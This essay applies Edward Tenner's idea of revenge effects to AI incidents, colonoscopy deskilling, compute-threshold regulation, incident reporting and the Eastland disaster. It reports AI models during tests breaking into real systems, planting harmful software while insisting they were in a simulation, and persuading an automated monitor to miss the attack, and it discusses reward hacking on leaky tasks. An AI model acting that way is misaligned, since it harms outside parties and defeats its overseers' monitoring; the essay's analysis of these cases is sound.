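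Anthropic's first report, published on July 30 after a review of 141,006 test runs, treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* withdrew that explanation because it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. The assessment found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task.

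In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 placed harmful software in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task, and these copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. When the researchers reran the incident from intermediate points with stronger clues that the setting was real, the model acknowledged that it might do harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model's reasoning was persuasive enough that one of Anthropic's automated monitors, tested on the transcript afterwards, accepted the claim that it was in a simulation and missed the attack.

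The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised that the systems were real, but this may have been luck, since it continued in most reruns.

Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. This supports blaming the set-up, and it is a good example of what Tenner calls tight coupling, since one contractor's mistake reached organisations that had nothing to do with the test. But the set-up can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions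 after testers had deliberately given it internet access. And when Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, that model took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The set-up was the same for all three, so the difference must come from the models. (How well these rates predict behaviour on the real internet is uncertain, because the models said they were in a simulation and this time they were right.)

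Tests meant to protect the public from AI hacking exposed some of the public to it. For the organisations affected, that is as clear a revenge effect as any in Tenner's book. The testing programme as a whole probably isn't one, since only seven runs led to break-ins and the tests still produced information about the models. The objective was misspecified because it included something to find but did not account for other people's property. The break-ins are closer to negative side effects than to reward hacking, since the models were still trying to solve the exercise. Anthropic looked for a single root cause in the training and did not find one. It is judging its own products, although it has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to investigate.

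### Doctors after AI arrives

The software in the last case did roughly what its makers intended. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel through a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors who were used to this help worked without it. The 19 doctors, at four Polish centres, had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before their centres introduced AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did unaided, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

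When the doctors used the AI, the rate was 25.3%, which was higher than their unaided rate at the time but lower than the 28.4% before the software arrived. That drop could be due to chance. If it is real, patients were worse off even with the AI switched on, which would pass Tenner's strictest test. If it isn't, the loss matters mainly when the AI is unavailable or misses something, and the technology may still do more good than harm. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the study does not show that the doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths.

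Other changes could also explain the result. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubts that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may only have changed their habits. In a letter with the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the job, which is harmful only if hospitals let the unaided skills lapse. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as a way to generate hypotheses and call for proper trials.

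A later trial in Norway did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Among the experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm did not change significantly. It was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell back to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their rate afterwards was no better than before they used AI. The trial used a different measure from the Polish study. It also tested doctors after the AI had been removed, whereas the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that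 the Polish effect may be real but temporary. I find that plausible, and it would fit Osmani's point about habits.

In Japan, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found that their unaided detection rates did not decline. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring. But a letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that examinations done with AI found fewer large adenomas and less than half the rate of invasive cancer. It suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. The detection rate is a proxy for preventing cancer, and it counts an examination that finds one tiny adenoma the same as an examination that finds a dangerous one.

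If hospitals adopt the software to raise detection rates, their objective may be misspecified. But that doesn't explain the Polish result, because there the detection rate itself fell. If the drop was a loss of skill, it happened because doctors relied on a tool that worked, as Tenner's early buyers of antilock brakes did.

### Who does the adapting

In most of Tenner's cases, the technology stays the same and something else adapts to it, such as drivers or insects. The colonoscopy study fits this pattern, since the doctors adapted to software that stayed the same. In reward hacking, the technology itself changes to exploit a loophole, because training samples many behaviours and strengthens whichever ones score well.

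*Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training teams of AI agents, illustrates how much work this makes for developers. The developers audited their tasks before training but still had to merge 305 fixes across 114 collections of tasks during the run. Some tasks had leaked the answers, for instance by leaving the correct solution in a project's stored history. Other fixes were for tasks that were broken rather than exploitable.

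Reward hacking resembles the case of Spufford's beetle, which gains by surviving the spray, but in AI training the developer runs the selection. Unlike a farmer, who can't stop insects from breeding, a developer can pause training, repair the test and start again. Nobody can rerun Philadelphia in the 1990s without burglar alarms, but researchers can replay an AI incident with one piece of evidence changed, as Anthropic did.

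Vaid's agents do not fit this division perfectly. They were no longer being trained, and they changed their behaviour because of what they saw others do and what was approved in the record. In that respect they resemble one of Tenner's crowds, except that the crowd consists of the technology itself rather than the people using it.

### Were these the perils people feared?

Tenner wrote that, almost always, "the real perils are not those we feared" (quoted in *Things Do Indeed Bite Back*, an essay on his book). Reward hacking is a fairly strong counterexample. Wiener described the general problem decades before it occurred, and researchers had named it and begun to study it well before AI agents were writing software on a large scale.

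According to Freethink, Arthur Samuel, a computing expert at IBM, dismissed Wiener's fears on the grounds that nothing comes out of a machine "which has not been put in". The boat agent's behavior fits both men's views, since people had put the points there for it to collect. But the result would have surprised someone who shared Samuel's confidence more than someone who had read Wiener, who would have expected it.

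Whether the incident confirms the maxim also depends on how precisely one describes the peril. Anthropic feared that its models could hack, so it tested them, but its checks before release gave no warning that they would hack during a test. It had never tried an exercise that seemed partly simulated and partly real and had no intended solution within its limits. If one unexpected detail is enough, almost any accident will confirm the maxim.

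Loss of skill is better evidence for Tenner. None of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* concerns AI's effect on its users' abilities. But a single list doesn't show everything the field was worried about, and Budzyń and colleagues note that the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy had advised caution about deskilling in 2019. The size of the drop still surprised the researchers, who told The Hospitalist that they had expected a small effect at most and had assumed that experienced doctors would be less affected.

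The fear has since become common. Scientific American reports a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. If the Norwegian trial's finding holds and doctors do as well as before once the AI is gone, people may have come to fear this peril too much. That would also fit Tenner's maxim, though not in the way he meant.

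## What the two views imply for governing AI

Tenner's advice about AI is mostly for the people who use it. In 2018 he told Knowledge at Wharton that people should use algorithms but keep trusting their own common sense. When the interviewer asked how to balance efficiency against its drawbacks, he replied that it depends on people's behaviour and "is not something that can be decided by policy". He was talking about individuals who hand over as much of their lives as possible to algorithms. The question did not concern dangerous models or safety rules, so his answer is not an argument against regulating AI.

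The remark seems too strong even about personal habits. A doctor whose hospital buys AI for colonoscopies may have no say in the purchase, and the hospital could require her to do some examinations without it. One of Tenner's own examples also counts against him. In U.S. 1's *Testing the Limits of Big Data*, a newspaper profile from 2018, he discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. An airspeed sensor iced over, the autopilot handed control back to the pilots, the alarms confused them, and they stalled the plane. Tenner credits aircraft makers with learning from this by ranking alarms in a strict hierarchy, which pilots could not have achieved by being more careful.

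### What has aged in his view of AI

Two of Tenner's 2018 claims are out of date. He said that nobody can build tacit knowledge, the things people know but can't put into words, into an AI system. But a model can now learn a pattern from examples without anyone stating the rule. He also said that a child can explain an unfamiliar proverb, while an algorithm would struggle unless the proverb was in its database. Chatbots now routinely explain unfamiliar proverbs. Wired's *You Can't Lick a Badger Twice* (2025) describes how Google's search engine explained that saying, which a user had made up, as meaning that you can't trick someone a second time. The software wrongly treated the saying as real, but its interpretation of the metaphor made sense.

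Tenner's warning about dependence doesn't rest on either claim. He told U.S. 1 that the fewer exceptions a system produces, the more people trust it, so they may be out of practice when it fails. If that is right, more reliable AI makes the problem worse. The Polish colonoscopy study is some evidence for his warning, though the later Norwegian trial is not.

Tenner also praised aircraft designers for giving crucial tasks to several computers with different hardware and software written by different people. How much this helps depends on whether the systems fail independently. Suppose two monitors check an AI's actions, and each misses one dangerous action in 100. Both will miss one in 10,000 if their mistakes are unrelated, but one in 200 if the second misses half of what the first misses. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion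 Programming*, had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran each on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. AI monitors may well have this problem, since developers train many models on similar data.

Tenner's more recent interviews add little about AI. In Inside CVC's *Edward Tenner on Unintended Consequences, Deep Organizations, and Boardroom Risk*, recorded after the Lisbon funicular crash of September 2025, the host asked for today's equivalent of the Hindenburg's smoking lounge in AI, robotics or climate technology. Tenner answered with the history of the smoking lounge. The summary of a July 2025 interview, New Books Network's *Edward Tenner, "Why the Hindenburg Had a Smoking Lounge"* (2025), doesn't mention AI. A remark in Harvard Magazine that society seems uncritically infatuated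 with AI is the magazine's, not Tenner's.

Tenner gave Inside CVC a general rule that applies to AI: launch a technology carefully, monitor it, and be ready to retreat quickly. Reversibility matters most to him. He called an extreme precautionary principle, under which people do nothing that might have bad consequences, "a formula for stagnation".

### Lifeboats on the Eastland

Tenner's classic case of a safety measure that backfired is the Eastland, a Great Lakes excursion steamer. After the Titanic sank in 1912 with too few lifeboats for everyone aboard, reformers demanded boats for all. On 24 July 1915 the Eastland, carrying 2,500 passengers, rolled over beside its dock in Chicago, and 844 people died. In *Unintended consequences*, a 2011 TED talk, Tenner blamed the disaster partly on extra lifeboats, which had made an unstable ship more unstable.

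The law at issue, the Seamen's Act, was not due to take effect until November 1915. Christensen (2015), in *Remembering The Eastland*, explains that a 1912 federal circular had already tied lifeboat space to the number of passengers, which cut the ship's limit from 2,200 to 2,000 for the 1913 season. Fearing that the Act would cut the limit further, the owners added three boats and six rafts in early July 1915, and an inspector licensed the ship for 2,500 passengers and 70 crew. The owners could thus carry more passengers by adding boats, and nobody had to check whether the ship would stay upright with the added weight of both.

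The new boats and rafts weighed 10 to 14 tons and sat on the top deck of a ship that displaced roughly 2,600 tons. If the equipment was 25 feet above the ship's centre of gravity, 14 tons would have raised that centre by about an inch and a half, which matters little on a stable ship. The 500 passengers above the 1913 limit weighed more, about 35 tons at 140 pounds each. That spring the owners had also laid between 30 and nearly 60 tons of concrete on the decks. Tenner told Inside CVC that the decks had to be stiffened to install the lifeboats, which would make the boats more to blame, but according to Christensen the concrete was meant to strengthen rotting wood.

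In *Eastland* (1995), the standard history, Hilton blames the lifeboats together with earlier alterations. According to a summary of the book by Menrva Books (1996), changes during the ship's first season left it only marginally stable, it nearly capsized in 1904, and the boats and rafts were the "final straw". The ship capsized the first time it carried its new full load. Hilton also rejects the popular story that the passengers caused the disaster by rushing to one side. Tenner repeats a version of that story in *A Model Disaster* (2012), his essay for Popular Science.

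Others blamed the ballast, water that the crew pumped into tanks low in the hull to steady the ship. In the view of Marine Review (1915), the tanks were empty or nearly so. In *The Eastland*, Judge FitzHenry (1935) upheld a finding that the ship was seaworthy and that the engineer had mishandled the tanks. The ruling doesn't settle the cause, because the case was about limiting the owners' liability, and the appeal court had to accept the finding if any substantial evidence supported it. The historian Michael McCarthy told Chicago magazine that he suspects a cover-up and that the owners tried to blame the engineer.

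These explanations are compatible, since bad ballasting is most dangerous on a ship with little stability to spare. The lifeboats were probably a contributing cause, but the evidence doesn't show that the ship would have survived that morning without them.

People could have foreseen the danger. Christensen reports that in December 1913 a shipping executive, A. A. Schantz, told a Senate committee that the proposed law would make ships top-heavy and probably cause one to capsize on the Great Lakes. He had an obvious interest in avoiding the cost of more boats, but he was right about the risk. Lawmakers should therefore check AI companies' objections to safety rules even when those objections are self-serving.

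The rule wasn't dangerous for every ship. Two weeks after the disaster, workers loaded 7,500 sandbags of 100 pounds each onto the steamer Christopher Columbus and moved them all to one side. The ship tilted 12 degrees, which the experts aboard considered a success. The inspectors could have tested the Eastland this way, but they had no authority to require it. One of them told the inquiry that his staff couldn't calculate a ship's stability. The rules relied on counting lifeboats because inspectors were able to do that.

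Tenner wrote in *Why Things Bite Back* that the means of preventing disasters "sometimes created the risk of even larger ones" (quoted in Rollins College's *Technological limitations*). The lifeboat rule had a revenge effect for the Eastland's passengers, but judging whether the whole policy did would require counting the people that lifeboats saved on other ships.

### Training compute as a proxy for danger

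AI regulators are in a similar position to the ship inspectors because they can count computing operations more easily than they can measure danger. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶.

Researchers often estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the European threshold. Training it on another trillion tokens would raise the total to 1.02 × 10²⁵ and bring the model under the stricter rules, but would hardly change what it can do.

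A developer could stay under the threshold in more useful ways than stopping training early. It could train a small model on a large model's answers, which would give the small model many of the same abilities with little compute. To close this loophole, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines count the compute used to generate training data. The developer could also let a model reason for longer when people use it, which improves the answers without adding to training compute.

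Even if nobody games the threshold, it will stop covering some of the abilities it covered when it was set. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations when California passed its law in 2025 would take about an eighth of that two years later, so a new model could have the same ability without being covered by the law.

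A threshold that developers evade is ineffective, but it has a revenge effect only if it leaves people less safe than they would be with no rule. That could happen if developers built dangerous abilities into small models, which are easier to steal and copy, but nobody has shown that it has happened.

Rules that depend on release carry a more immediate risk. If a developer faces strict duties when it sells a model but few when it tests one, it has a reason to keep its riskiest models in-house, where outsiders see less of them. The 2026 break-ins happened during tests. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reported that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. Formal investigations may soon settle the question. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission plans to open investigations of OpenAI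 and Anthropic as soon as that month. SB 53 partly covers the gap in oversight of in-house models by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

Regulators still have good reasons to use training compute thresholds. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but can test for dangerous abilities only once a model exists. Compute is also easy to calculate and hard to dispute. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend thresholds as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination, but say they shouldn't by themselves determine which precautions a developer must take. Sara Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, replies that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for fixed thresholds to work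 well.

The European law partly answers Hooker's objection. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model isn't risky, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold itself. California's law requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory, regular revision is one way to stop a faulty objective from doing serious harm. But it works only if regulators revise faster than the technology changes, and an eight-month halving time leaves them little time.

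### Reporting incidents and auditing developers

Incident reporting is closer to what Tenner recommends. In his TED talk, he described how Harvey Cushing, a founder of modern neurosurgery, killed patients in his early operations but kept detailed records and learned from them.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives them 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

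A short reporting deadline helps officials contain an incident but doesn't help them much to understand it. Anthropic took about six weeks to withdraw its first explanation of the break-ins, so a report filed within 72 hours, or even 15 days, might have recorded the wrong cause. After the Air France crash, investigators took about two years to recover the flight recorders and another year to publish their final report. If AI regulators want to learn from incidents the way people in aviation do, they will need follow-up reports and investigators who can examine the evidence for themselves.

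The legal definition of an incident is another proxy. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards also counts, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Anthropic break-ins probably wouldn't qualify, because they injured nobody and the company found no attempt at concealment. Other developers could still learn from near misses like these.

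Incident counts can also mislead. Anthropic found break-ins because it reviewed its past test runs, while a company that never looked would have had nothing to report. If the public or the regulator treats a high count as a sign of bad practice, companies have a reason to look less hard. The reporting rule would then leave everyone knowing less.

Audits could help, because an auditor can ask which problems a company didn't look for. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028, so there are no audit results to judge yet.

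The Eastland shows how audits could fail. An inspector examined the ship and certified it for more passengers about three weeks before it capsized. An audit could similarly pass a dangerous AI model if it checked only whether the company followed its own procedures. Auditors would need to run their own tests, or at least see the raw results. A yearly audit would also miss models that a company trained and replaced between audits.

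### Learning from failure or preventing it

Tenner's history suggests that people usually cope with new technology by noticing what goes wrong and fixing it. In the TED talk he imagined a committee assessing agriculture 10,000 years ago. It would have reported worse nutrition, perhaps shorter lives, women grinding grain all day and growing inequality, and might well have recommended abandoning agriculture. He used the example to argue that an advance assessment can reject something of enormous long-term value.

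But the committee would have been right about the first few hundred years, as Tenner admits. The example is also selected, like his folder of clippings, but in the opposite direction. People can look back on agriculture because their ancestors survived it, and a technology that killed everyone who used it would leave nobody to look back on it.

Tenner doesn't always think repair catches up. He told U.S. 1 that after a bridge fails, engineers adopt a new design and push it further until, about 30 years later, they have forgotten the lesson and another bridge fails. In Popular Science he drew on his teacher William McNeill, who suggested that successful reforms shift risk to less organised places. Levees, for example, prevent most floods, but the narrowed river does more damage when it breaks through.

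Tenner also said in the TED talk that technological capabilities grow geometrically while the ability to model their long-term behaviour grows only arithmetically. If two quantities start at 1, and one doubles at each step while the other gains 1, they reach 16 and 5 after four steps. Tenner's overall conclusion in the talk was cheerful, but this claim gives a reason to worry about relying on repair.

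Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case for resilience, meaning the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organisations adopt technology slowly, so AI will change society over decades and leave time to adapt. They expect companies to give AI systems important responsibilities only after the systems have proved reliable in lower-stakes tasks. They also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because everyone would then depend on the same few models and a single flaw could affect them all. In Tenner's terms, this safety measure would have a revenge effect.

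In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani updated this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They now call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, and still think that human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI has its effects. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

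The most serious reply to the case for resilience is that people must survive a failure and have time to recover from it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that trial and error can't work against a threat that could end humanity or permanently cripple it, because nobody would get to learn from the error. Even a small risk of this kind adds up, since a 1% chance each year comes to about 63% over a century.

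In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound basis for figures like that 1%, because there are no comparable past events to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. That is a good reason to distrust the figure, but it doesn't show that the risk is low.

Their expectation that systems will first have to prove reliable is more vulnerable. It assumes that good behaviour when little is at stake predicts good behaviour when a lot is. Dubiński and colleagues' models passed standard tests and still misbehaved elsewhere, so a record of reliability can be misleading. Slow adoption may not protect people either, since the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't adopted those models. However, the damage was limited, and the company was able to investigate and change its practices, as resilience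 is supposed to allow.

Tenner's rule that people should launch only what they can withdraw puts him closer to the safety researchers than his historical account does. Under that rule, a developer should have to show before launch that it can detect a failure in time and shut the system down. If it can't, the rule doesn't support launching anyway and learning from what happens.

The Eastland's history also suggests that time alone isn't enough. The ship nearly capsized in 1904 and listed badly several times after that. When people doubted its safety, a later owner ran half-page newspaper advertisements offering a reward to anyone who could prove it unseaworthy. The reforms after the disaster seem to have worked, since Christensen writes that no American passenger vessel suffered such a loss of life in the following hundred years. But nobody tested the ship's stability during the eleven years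 of warnings before the disaster.
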